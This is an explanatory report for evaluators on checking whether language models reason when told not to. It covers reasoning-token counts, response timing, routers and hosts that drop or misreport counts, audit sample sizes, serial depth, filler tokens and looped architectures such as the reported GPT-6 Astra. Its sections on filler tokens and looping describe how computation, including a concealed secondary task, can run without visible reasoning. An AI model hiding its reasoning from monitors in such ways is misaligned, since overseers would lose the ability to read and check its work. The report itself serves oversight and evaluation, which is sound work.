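Nous Research compared the total number of characters in the returned reasoning and answer with the number of output tokens billed, to find out whether developers were shortening the text. Open-weight models returned about 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Gemini models returned about one, so their text was roughly a third of the expected length. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned only 0.3, and their text did not get longer as the reasoning did, which suggested a summary. An evaluator can use the same comparison to detect missing text, provided the output token count is correct.

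### Timing the response

Reasoning takes time, so a model that reasons first will usually start its answer later. The evaluator can measure the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply.

*Gemini Hidden Reasoning*, a developer's blog post, compares how long several models took to start responding when asked for a story about a robot, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 9.76 seconds on average, compared with 0.47 seconds for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. The developer had not realised that the newer model reasoned by default. Setting its thinking budget to zero cut the delay to 0.40 seconds.

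Short reasoning is much harder to detect from response times. In Ben_B's requests, GPT-5.6 generated 60 to 92 reasoning tokens per second. At that rate, 400 reasoning tokens would add roughly four to seven seconds, but 20 would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. In the robot test, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, took 1.69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.29 seconds. That is too much variation to detect a 0.3-second delay in a single response. Averaging 100 independent responses would reduce the standard error to about 0.23 seconds, which might still be too large to detect the delay, and an average can't identify which responses involved reasoning.

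A busy server or a long prompt can also slow a response, and a returned summary of the reasoning can make the reasoning look faster than it was. When *Gemini Hidden Reasoning* requested Gemini's thoughts, the first token arrived after about 1.6 seconds because it belonged to the thoughts. The evaluator should therefore measure the time to the first token of the answer.

The ideal baseline for the timing check is the same model with reasoning turned off, but that option isn't available for models like GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can instead use very easy questions in the same format, though the model may reason about those too. They can also use responses with a reported count of zero reasoning tokens, but then the timing check relies on the count it is supposed to test.

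Timing is more useful for checking counts across many responses. In Ben_B's worst case, GPT-5.6 would have had to generate about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds to produce the reported output. The reasoning counts implied a plausible speed for all 715 requests, and their correlation with response time was 0.92. This is good evidence that the reasoning counts were roughly right and the output counts were wrong. Timing wouldn't reveal an error of a few dozen tokens.

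### How far to trust the count

A reasoning token count is better evidence than missing reasoning text, because a developer can hide the text and still report the count. Anthropic charges the same whether it returns a summary of the reasoning or nothing, so its customers have a financial reason to check the counts. Outsiders can also find contradictions between the reported fields, as Ben_B and dogleg did.

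Still, the developer runs the model, counts the tokens and reports the total. The bill can't be used to check that count independently. When Ben_B multiplied the reported output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's price, the result was $112.437, exactly the amount charged to the account. OpenAI had evidently calculated the charge from the same inflated count.

Some responses include a complete copy of the reasoning, encrypted so that only the model's developer can read it. Anthropic puts this copy in the signature of each thinking block, and OpenAI can return one for use in later requests. Anthropic tells API users not to interpret the signature field, which would include treating a long signature as a sign of a lot of reasoning.

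Reasoning token counts can also cover different things depending on the developer and the date. In 2025, Nous Research found that Claude's reasoning count covered only the shortened text, and that some other models' reasoning counts were larger than the counts for their whole output. According to Anthropic's current documentation, its count covers the full reasoning. An evaluator who compares old and new results should therefore save the complete usage records, the date, and the documentation that applied.

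None of these problems suggests that a developer has deliberately reported zero reasoning tokens for a model that reasoned, though an outsider cannot directly rule it out. To audit a count fully, the outsider would need the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output) in order to run the model and record every token it generated.

### Running an open-weight model

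With an open-weight model, an evaluator can save the tokens as the network generates them. If the saved sequence for 37 × 48 + 59 contains only formatting and the digits of 1,835, the model generated no reasoning tokens. Any working the model did write out would be in the sequence for the evaluator to read.

The evaluator has to save the raw tokens, because the software that runs the model may remove reasoning or formatting before it displays the answer. The evaluator should also save the exact input. If the evaluator closes the reasoning section in advance, the closing tokens are part of that input, and the record should show that the model did not write them. Using a company that hosts the same model is less conclusive, because the evaluator must again rely on someone else's records, which may change before they reach the evaluator (covered in "When an intermediary drops or alters the count").

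The evaluator can also use an open-weight model to test the other checks. They can generate some responses with no reasoning, some with 20 reasoning tokens and some with 400, then see in which ones the timing and subtraction checks detect reasoning. This gives a rough idea of how much reasoning each check could miss, though a developer's servers may be less predictable than the evaluator's own.

By running an open model, testers can determine whether it generated reasoning tokens on those questions. They can't use that result to verify a response from a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, even if the two models get similar scores.

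## When an intermediary drops or alters the count

An evaluator who reaches a model through a router or a cloud host sees the token count only after other companies' software has handled it. That software can change the request so that the model reasons more than the evaluator wanted, and it can remove the reasoning or its count from the response. Most of the documented cases are reports from individual users, who often couldn't tell which company's software was at fault.

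### The path of one request

Suppose an evaluator sends 37 × 48 + 59 to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, through OpenRouter with the reasoning effort set to `low`. The request and response go through these steps:

1. The evaluator's program builds the request, usually with a software library that puts the settings into the router's format.
2. The router picks a host, which is a company that runs the model, and translates the settings into the host's format. It may change the effort level here or replace it with a token budget.
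3. The host's software applies the settings and runs the model. If the software ignores the effort setting, the model runs at its default effort.
4. The model generates a single sequence of tokens. The host's software splits the sequence into reasoning and answer, then counts the tokens. It may split the sequence in the wrong place or fail to count the reasoning separately.
5. The router converts the response into its own format, and may leave out the reasoning text.
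6. The library hands the response to the evaluator's program, which saves some of the fields. The count can get lost here if the library or the program looks for it under the wrong name.

Each host sets up its own software, so a check on one host doesn't cover the others. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts for this one model.

### Settings that change on the way in

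The best-documented failure of a reasoning setting happened on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b through several hosts on a mathematics competition, the 2025 AIME, with effort set to high. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Azure's was 80%. Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft employee, explained that Azure had been using an old version of vLLM, a program for running open-weight models. That version ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. After Microsoft fixed the problem, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

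Azure's customers had asked for high effort and got less reasoning than that. An evaluator who had asked for low effort would have got more reasoning than requested, which would probably have raised the score. The requests still succeeded, and someone found the fault by comparing scores across hosts. Amazon and Google's cloud also scored well below the leading hosts in the updated results, and Willison doesn't explain why.

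Routers add a further risk because they may send each question to a different host. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, OpenRouter picks a host at random for each request, favouring those with better prices, speed and reliability. A host that doesn't support one of the settings can still receive the request and ignore that setting. For tools, response formats and verbosity, OpenRouter uses only hosts that support the requested setting, if there are any, but this rule doesn't cover reasoning effort. Within a single test, some hosts could therefore apply the evaluator's effort setting while others ignore it.

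Translation can also loosen a setting. For Anthropic's models, OpenRouter turns an effort level into a thinking budget with this formula, where L is the request's limit on output tokens and r is a ratio that depends on the effort level:

budget = max(min(L × r, 128,000), 1,024)

At `minimal` effort, r is 0.1. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, L × r is 200, but the formula raises the budget to 1,024. An evaluator who asked for minimal reasoning would have let the model use about half its token limit for reasoning, which is more than enough for most short arithmetic problems.

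If a Gemini 3 model doesn't support the requested thinking level, OpenRouter uses the nearest supported one. A request for `minimal` on Gemini 3.7 Flash would presumably run at `low` instead of returning Google's usual error, and the evaluator might not notice.

### Reasoning text that disappears or moves

OpenRouter's `exclude` option hides reasoning without stopping it, but the option works on only one of OpenRouter's two main interfaces. On Chat Completions, the older interface, it removes the reasoning text, though the customer still pays for the reasoning. The Responses interface returns the reasoning even when the option is set. An older setting, `include_reasoning: false`, has the same effect as `exclude`. Groq, another host, added its own `include_reasoning` setting in August 2025 to control whether the response contains a reasoning field, according to its *Changelog*.

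When `exclude` is on, the usage record may be the only evidence of reasoning. In OpenRouter's example, a request with a cap of 300 tokens used 302 output tokens, of which 301 were reasoning tokens and one was visible.

Even when a host returns the reasoning, an evaluator's program may miss it by checking the wrong field. According to *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on mozilla.ai's blog, vLLM and xAI call the field `reasoning_content`, Ollama calls it `thinking`, and Groq calls it `reasoning`. A program that checks only `reasoning_content` would miss the reasoning in a response from Ollama or Groq.

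The location of the reasoning can vary between models on a single host too. Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* says that most open models on Google's cloud return their reasoning in `reasoning_content`, but DeepSeek R1 and MiniMax M2 put it at the start of the answer, between a pair of tags. In the sample response from MiniMax M2, the reasoning field is empty and the reasoning count is 0, yet the answer field opens with several paragraphs of reasoning. If the evaluator's program took only the last number from that field, it would get the final answer and miss the reasoning before it.

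The opposite mistake is to label an answer as reasoning. *Answer delivered entirely in reasoning tokens instead of content*, a March 2026 report by the developer toomingos, describes this problem with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, accessed through OpenRouter and a host called Parasail. In 37 of 190 messages (19.5%), the final answer arrived in the reasoning field and the answer field was empty. One usage record listed 56 of 68 output tokens as reasoning, although the reasoning field contained a finished answer about visitor numbers in Amsterdam, formatted with bold type.

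These data come from one developer and one application. The issue records no fix and doesn't establish whether the model, Parasail or OpenRouter caused the problem. The model may have left out the marker that normally ends its reasoning, which would have made the software treat everything as reasoning. For an evaluator, such a response is a false alarm, because the count is positive even though the counted text may contain no reasoning. With `exclude` on, the answer would disappear too, and a scoring program might mark a correct response as wrong.

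### Counts of zero beside visible reasoning

A host can also report zero reasoning tokens for a response that contains reasoning. In November 2025, a user on Google's forum asked *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* The user had sent the same question to gpt-oss-120b on Google's cloud at low and high effort. At low effort, the model wrote one five-word sentence of reasoning, and the record listed 612 output tokens. At high effort, it wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, and the record listed 2,067 output tokens. Both records listed 0 reasoning tokens. The user asked whether this was a bug, and the thread shows no reply from Google.

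Google Cloud's documentation shows that this user's records were not unusual. It includes eleven sample responses, each from a different open model with reasoning turned on. Seven have a reasoning count of 0, and the other four have no reasoning count. The gpt-oss-120b sample has a 42-word answer but 201 output tokens, so an evaluator who compared the two would have suspected hidden reasoning even without seeing the reasoning text.

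The samples with a zero count have timestamps from September 2025 to February 2026. The two newest samples, from Gemma 4 in April 2026 and GLM 5.2 in August, contain reasoning but no count. Google may have stopped returning the false zero, but it hasn't announced a fix there, and the correct count is still missing.

Groq had the same problem. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a user asked gpt-oss-120b for 2 + 2 at high effort. The response included reasoning text, but the record showed 40 output tokens and no reasoning tokens. Someone replied on Groq's forum that it was "an issue on our end" and promised another post once it was fixed. The thread has no such post, and Groq's changelog lists no fix up to April 2026. Groq may have fixed the count without announcing it, so an evaluator would have to test whether it is now correct.

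These false zeros were easy to spot because the reasoning text was in the same response. If a router had removed the text, the evaluator would have seen only a short answer and a reported count of zero, which looks exactly like a verified response.

### Zero and missing

A missing count gives the evaluator no claim to test, unlike a reported count of zero, which is a claim that the model generated no reasoning tokens. That claim can be wrong, as on Google's cloud and Groq.

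An evaluator can't assume that a missing reasoning count means zero. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface returned no count for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the same model on Google's cloud reported 78 reasoning tokens, according to *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*. A missing count is harder to interpret for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which omits it at the low thinking level. *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview* reports that the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, always returned a count, so the change could be deliberate or a bug.

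Logging software often erases this difference. In Python, a common programming language, a program might read the count like this:

`usage.get("reasoning_tokens", 0)`

The 0 at the end tells Python what to return if the field doesn't exist. Programmers include it because a missing value can make later calculations fail. For the three responses to 37 × 48 + 59 described earlier, the stored values would be:

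| Count in the raw response | Stored with a default of 0 | Stored without a default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 |
| None | 0 | Missing |

After the program saves these values, nobody can tell the first response from the third without the raw records. A database column with a default of 0 causes the same problem.

The default of 0 also hides programming mistakes. OpenAI nests `reasoning_tokens` in a group of fields within the usage record, while Google Cloud's samples put it directly in the record. A program written for Google's layout would find no count in an OpenAI record and save 0, even if the true count was 400. If the input count is also 0, the record must be wrong, since the model read a question.

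Some logging systems do not record the reasoning count. *Thinking Tokens Are Invisible in Your Logs and Loud on Your Bill*, a blog post, explains that many teams built their logging before reasoning models existed, so it records only the visible answer. OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, now has a field for reasoning tokens, but a programmer may still have to write the code that fills it.

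Rejecting only the responses with visible reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model reasons on 200 of 1,000 questions. The rule rejects those 200 responses if the reasoning text comes back intact, but none of them if a router strips the text. The evaluator could easily conclude from the lack of rejections that the model had followed the instructions. The section "Scoring when some responses reasoned or cannot be verified" covers how much the 200 responses distort the score.

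### Checking the whole route

An evaluator who has to use an intermediary can catch most of these failures with the following procedure:

1. Fix the host. On OpenRouter, the evaluator can name one host in `order`, set `allow_fallbacks` to false so that no other host steps in, and set `require_parameters` to true to exclude hosts that don't support all the settings. The name should identify one endpoint, since `deepinfra` covers several versions of a model and `deepinfra/turbo` only one.
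2. Save the complete raw response before any program extracts fields from it, along with the exact request, the host and the date.
3. Store a missing count as missing, and report how many responses lack one.
4. Send some questions that should trigger reasoning, with reasoning turned on, and see whether a positive count comes back.
5. Repeat a random sample of the test through the developer's own API and compare the records.

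Sending every request to the same host doesn't guarantee that the host applies the settings. Azure supported the reasoning effort setting in principle, but its old software ignored it. The evaluator should also check OpenRouter's list of models, which shows whether reasoning is mandatory for each model, before relying on an effort of `none`.

The questions in step 4 are positive controls, meaning the evaluator knows roughly what the result should be. A model given a long multi-step problem at high effort should have a reasoning count well above zero. If the count is 0 or missing, the route can't be trusted to report reasoning, and zeros on the test questions aren't evidence that the model didn't reason. The user on Google's forum in effect ran a positive control by raising the effort from low to high. The output count more than tripled, but the reasoning count stayed at 0.

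Positive controls can also show whether the effort setting reaches the model. The evaluator can send the same 20 hard problems at low and high effort. If the model uses about the same number of output tokens at both levels, the host may be ignoring the setting.

The controls should resemble the real test as closely as possible. A control at high effort would not have revealed the problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its count disappears only at low effort. If the test runs at low effort, some controls should too, with problems hard enough that the model is likely to reason anyway. The controls should also use the same host, library and reply format as the test. Because a host can update its software at any time, the evaluator should spread the controls throughout the test.

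If reasoning is off during the test, a control with reasoning on can show that the route reports positive counts, but not that the off setting worked on a particular test question. Still, a zero on the test is much stronger evidence if the controls returned positive counts.

Repeating questions through the developer's own API helps separate the model's behaviour from the router's. If the direct responses all have a count of zero, while the routed responses have no count and use 300 more output tokens for the same short answers, the router or host has probably allowed reasoning that the evaluator meant to prevent. The evaluator should use the developer's native interface rather than a compatibility layer, because the count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was missing from responses sent through Google's own compatibility layer.

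With an open-weight model, the evaluator can run a copy on their own machine for this comparison. OpenAI also publishes tests for companies that host gpt-oss, along with the programs it used to run AIME and other benchmarks. Its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* recommends that customers who are unsure about a host run such evaluations themselves. A score far from the reference would suggest that something is wrong with the host, as it did with Azure, but wouldn't identify the cause.

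### How many responses to audit

Detailed checks take time, so an evaluator may apply them only to a random sample of the responses that passed the ordinary checks. This audit could involve reading each raw response, searching every field for reasoning, and comparing the output count with the length of the answer. If the audit finds no hidden reasoning, the evaluator can use the sample size to calculate an upper limit on how common it is among the responses that passed.

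Suppose a proportion p of the responses contain hidden reasoning and the audit would always detect it. The probability of finding none in n randomly chosen responses is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 1% or more of the responses involved hidden reasoning, an audit of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of it. Finding none therefore puts the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. When an audit finds none, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 3% for 100 responses and 0.1% for 3,000. If the audit finds one case in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

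The calculation depends on how well the audit detects reasoning. If it would catch only half of the cases, perhaps because short reasoning looks like formatting, then finding none in 300 responses shows only that the rate is below about 2%. The limit is roughly 3/(n × d), where n is the number of responses and d is the proportion of cases the audit would detect. If a false zero or a missing field makes detection impossible, d is zero and no number of clean responses can set a limit. The positive controls give a rough idea of d, but detecting 2,000 reasoning tokens in a control is little evidence that the audit would detect 20.

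The limit also applies only to the kind of response sampled. When an evaluator repeats 300 questions through the developer's API, the model generates 300 new responses. If none involves reasoning, the 1% limit applies to direct requests with those settings. It applies to the original routed responses only if the router and host handled the requests as the developer's API did, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

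The rate of hidden reasoning can be low overall but much higher on hard questions, where models are most likely to reason. If a fifth of the questions are hard and all the hidden reasoning is on those, an overall rate of 1% means the model reasoned on 5% of the hard ones. A random sample of 300 responses would include only about 60 to hard questions, too few to rule out a rate much below 5% among them. To rule out a rate above 1% on hard questions, the evaluator would need to audit 300 responses to hard questions.

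## Why zero reasoning tokens does not mean zero computation

Even when a model generates no reasoning tokens, it does a great deal of computation before it answers. The amount depends on the number of layers in the network, the length of the prompt and, in some newer designs, how many times the network runs the same layers. Of these, a usage record shows only the length of the prompt.

### What happens before the first answer token

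A transformer turns each token in a prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and runs the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from the positions before it. The layer then processes each position separately and passes the updated vectors to the next layer.

Within a layer, the computer can work on all the prompt's positions at once, because each position needs only results from the layer before. The layers themselves have to run one after another. A 5,000-token prompt therefore takes far more arithmetic than a 50-token prompt, but no more sequential steps. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the end of the prompt to predict the first token of the answer.

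Suppose a model has 80 layers and the question 37 × 48 + 59, with its instructions, is 50 tokens long. The model computes 80 × 50 = 4,000 vectors before it writes the first digit. Only one of these vectors produces the digit directly, but it can depend on nearly all the others through attention.

If layer 60 computes 37 × 48 = 1,776, layers 61 to 80 can use the result, but layers 1 to 59 can't until the model writes it down.

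### Serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one step, a model with L layers has a serial depth of about L when it produces the first token of an immediate answer, however long the prompt is. Each token it generates before that point adds another pass through all the layers. With t generated tokens, the limit is about:

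L(t + 1)

For a model with 80 layers, the computation behind an immediate answer is 80 layers deep. After 500 reasoning tokens, the depth can reach 80 × 501 = 40,080 layers.

Earlier answer tokens also count towards t. If "1,835" takes four tokens, the limit for the last one is 80 × 4 = 320, which is another reason to prefer questions with one-token answers.

Published depths are comparable only if they use the same unit. Some writers count individual operations instead of layers, which gives numbers several times larger. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate of about 400 serial operations for one forward pass of GPT-3. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the same model at 96 layers.

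Serial depth limits how many steps a model can do one after another, but it doesn't directly determine how hard a problem the model can solve. An 80-layer model can sometimes do a task with more than 80 steps by doing some of them at the same time. For example, tracking a ball under one of five cups through a written list of 1,024 swaps takes 1,024 steps if the model follows the swaps one by one. But a network could combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into 512 larger rearrangements, then combine those into 256, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Doubling the length of the list would add one more round.

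*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses this mathematically. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain sequential problems when the input can be arbitrarily long. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve two of these problems: tracking a changing state, as with the cups, and determining whether a path connects two points in a network. These results show that such a transformer can exist, but a particular model may not have learned to solve either problem.

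### Answering a two-step question in one pass

Take the question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother was Lula Hardaway. An 80-layer model might answer it as follows, although the layer numbers here are only for illustration:

1. In layers 1 to 25, the position of the song title collects the words "singer of" from earlier in the question. By layer 25, the vector there represents Stevie Wonder.
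2. In layers 26 to 40, the final position of the prompt reads that vector through attention, along with the request for a mother.
3. In layers 41 to 60, the network retrieves the mother's name.
4. The remaining layers turn the name into a prediction for the next token, and the model writes the first part of "Lula".

The name "Stevie Wonder" doesn't appear in the text, and a count of zero reasoning tokens would be correct, but the network still used the result of one step in the next.

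The same model could have both facts stored and still get the answer wrong. If it identifies the singer only at layer 65, the layers that retrieve the names of people's mothers have already run. Writing "Stevie Wonder" before the answer would solve this, because the name would then be available from layer 1.

Experiments support this explanation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises several earlier studies of two-step questions. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models internally identify the person who links the two steps, but found weaker evidence that they then complete the second step. Biran and colleagues (2024) located the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. When they copied a late layer's result back into an early layer, the model correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had previously got wrong. In those cases,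 the model apparently had the knowledge it needed but reached the first result too late to use it.

Longer questions leave less room for delay, which would help explain why Astra's accuracy fell as Subramani added steps to the question about Belgrade's airport. Accuracy may also have fallen because each extra fact is another chance to make a mistake.

### Why filler tokens add room but no depth

Filler tokens have no content relevant to the task. An evaluator might put 100 dots, or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Each token gives the network another position at which to compute, as do the fixed field names in a JSON reply. The network can process the question at these positions and use the results to produce the answer.

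Filler doesn't increase serial depth, because all the positions go through the same layers at the same time. For an 80-layer model, the comparison is:

| Input before the answer | Positions | Vectors computed | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token question | 50 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Question and 100 fixed filler tokens | 150 | 12,000 | 80 |
| Question and 100 generated reasoning tokens | 150 | 12,000 | 8,080 |

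The filler and the reasoning tokens involve the same number of vectors, but the reasoning allows a chain of steps about 100 times as long. Filler should therefore help most with work that the network can divide up. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the network can look up 74 at one position and 6 at another, then add them in a later layer. Filler can also help with a short chain of dependent steps by giving each step more positions to use, but only if the chain already fits within the layers.

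Whether the model writes the dots itself makes little difference, as long as the sequence is always the same. The model runs once for each dot, but a dot that was certain to come next carries no result back to the first layer. If the model can choose the filler, its choice can carry a result. For example, a model that stops after 35 dots could be using the length to store the number 35. An evaluator who allows filler should therefore fix both the sequence and its length.

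### Does filler improve the answers?

Early experiments showed little benefit from filler tokens. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with dots in a 2023 study and saw no improvement. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked reasoning for the specific task. That reasoning had to be in a form that the network could carry out in parallel.

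More recent models benefit without such training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported this for several commercial models in 2025. In a later test, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%. Two papers from July 2026 examined the effect in more detail.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each task had 1,000 problems, and each prompt included ten worked examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, came between the question and the answer. The researchers disabled reasoning through OpenRouter and started the answer for the model where the API allowed it. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

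| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication without filler | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

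The largest gain reported in the paper is 13 percentage points. In the comparison of 13 models, the largest gain that is safe to interpret is 11.2 points, for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points, but it often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those responses, which probably left a larger share of easy problems.

A third task, counting the variables in a short piece of code, was too easy for most of the models. The paper reports results only for Qwen3-235B, which did better with every kind of filler.

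The position of the filler also mattered. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the researchers repeated the word "pause" after a multiplication question, but only to 73.4% when they put the same filler before it. We would expect this if the network uses the extra positions to work on the problem, because positions before the question contain no information about it. Telling the model what the filler was for made no difference.

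Filler tokens can raise accuracy even when the model can't use them to work on the problem. In one test without worked examples, adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler may have helped by changing how attention was distributed or where the answer fell in the text. An improvement with filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used it for hidden reasoning.

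Some fillers can also ruin a test. Adding a list of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model began writing at length instead of giving short answers. Baherwani and colleagues measured the 90.6% baseline on a copy of the model they ran themselves. Through OpenRouter, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler. They attribute the gap to how the hosts had set up the model.

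To test whether a model could use filler for a hidden second task, the researchers told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever a product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications didn't drop. This rule is very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Filler didn't significantly improve results on two harder rules.

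Training didn't produce a lasting benefit from filler. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored 73.62% with filler and 73.19% without it on 10,000 problems, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also trained the model to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5, which improved its accuracy equally with and without filler. They tried this with only one model, so other models or training methods might do better.

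### Reading the computation at filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what the network does at the filler positions. They first measured the effect of filler on four kinds of question:

| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% to 72% | Not reported |
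| The sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21.1% to 24.1% | 27.3% to 35.6% |
| A letter from a name, such as the last letter of Haryana's capital | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| A short system of equations | 31.1% to 61.0% | 18.4% to 36.4% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet helped by similar amounts. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question didn't help. On the questions with one fact, DeepSeek V3's accuracy levelled off at about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items. Across the tests, the gains flattened as the filler got longer and then shrank when it was very long, so an evaluator can't assume that more filler is always better.

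Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers gave it an empty reasoning section. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When the researchers asked the model to write the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens to read the network's intermediate results. Normally, the network converts only the last layer's vector into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what they represent.

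When a model had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number usually appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The equations, which each require a short chain of dependent results, allow a more direct comparison between filler and written reasoning. Without filler, the results appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across many positions. When the model wrote out its working, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This supports the argument about depth, because filler spread a single pass over more positions but didn't add more passes in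 sequence. The comparison comes from averages over 500 examples of one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it proves filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the values stored at these positions. They took pairs of questions with the same added number but different facts, and copied the values at the filler positions from the first question into the second. This raised the typical rank of the first question's answer among the model's predictions from 96th to 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as the answer. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but they usually don't determine it alone.

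The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They gave another language model the 50 strongest tokens from the filler positions and asked it what the first model had been working on. The better of two such judges recovered the results in 82% to 94% of cases where the first model had answered correctly. But it relied heavily on context. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, the judge's success rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4%.

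Evaluators can therefore inspect some of the computation behind an open-weight model's immediate answer. The tasks were simple, their intermediate results were numbers or names, and nobody had trained the models to hide anything. The method requires the network's activations, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models such as Astra.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. If all L layers run r times, the serial depth of an immediate answer is r × L. An 80-layer model that runs all its layers four times therefore has a serial depth of 320, with no extra tokens in the prompt or the reply.

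Usually only a block of layers in the middle repeats. If b of the L layers are in the block, the depth is:

L + b(r − 1)

*The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model in which layers 2 and 3 run three times. The vectors go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. In an 80-layer model where 40 layers run four times, the depth would be 200.

A loop can pass on much more information than a written token. DeepSeek V3, which isn't looped, picks each token from about 129,000 possibilities, and only that choice goes back to the first layer. A loop in a network of the same width would send back a vector of about 7,000 numbers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) points out that looping also adds computation without using more memory or making the text longer.

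Repeating a layer is generally less useful than adding a new one, because the repeated layer has the same weights and so adds no new knowledge. Released looped models have mostly used few loops. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes one called Nanbeige 4.2 that runs 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Huginn, an experimental model, can run up to 64 loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes a literature review suggesting that larger models have used fewer loops, but the author had an AI model write the review and had not read most of the papers.

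Raschka explains that looping adds computation before the next token the same way ordinary layers do. It doesn't remove a model's written reasoning, but a looped model, like a larger ordinary model, may need fewer reasoning tokens for the same problem.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) described a "looping reasoning architecture" in OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes The Information as reporting that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning". Safety researchers were alarmed, and several worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026).

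Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting". He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also noted that OpenAI disputed the report.

Pachocki's statement limits how deep Astra can be but doesn't rule out looping, since a looped model can be as deep as an ordinary one. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies Astra uses some looping. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

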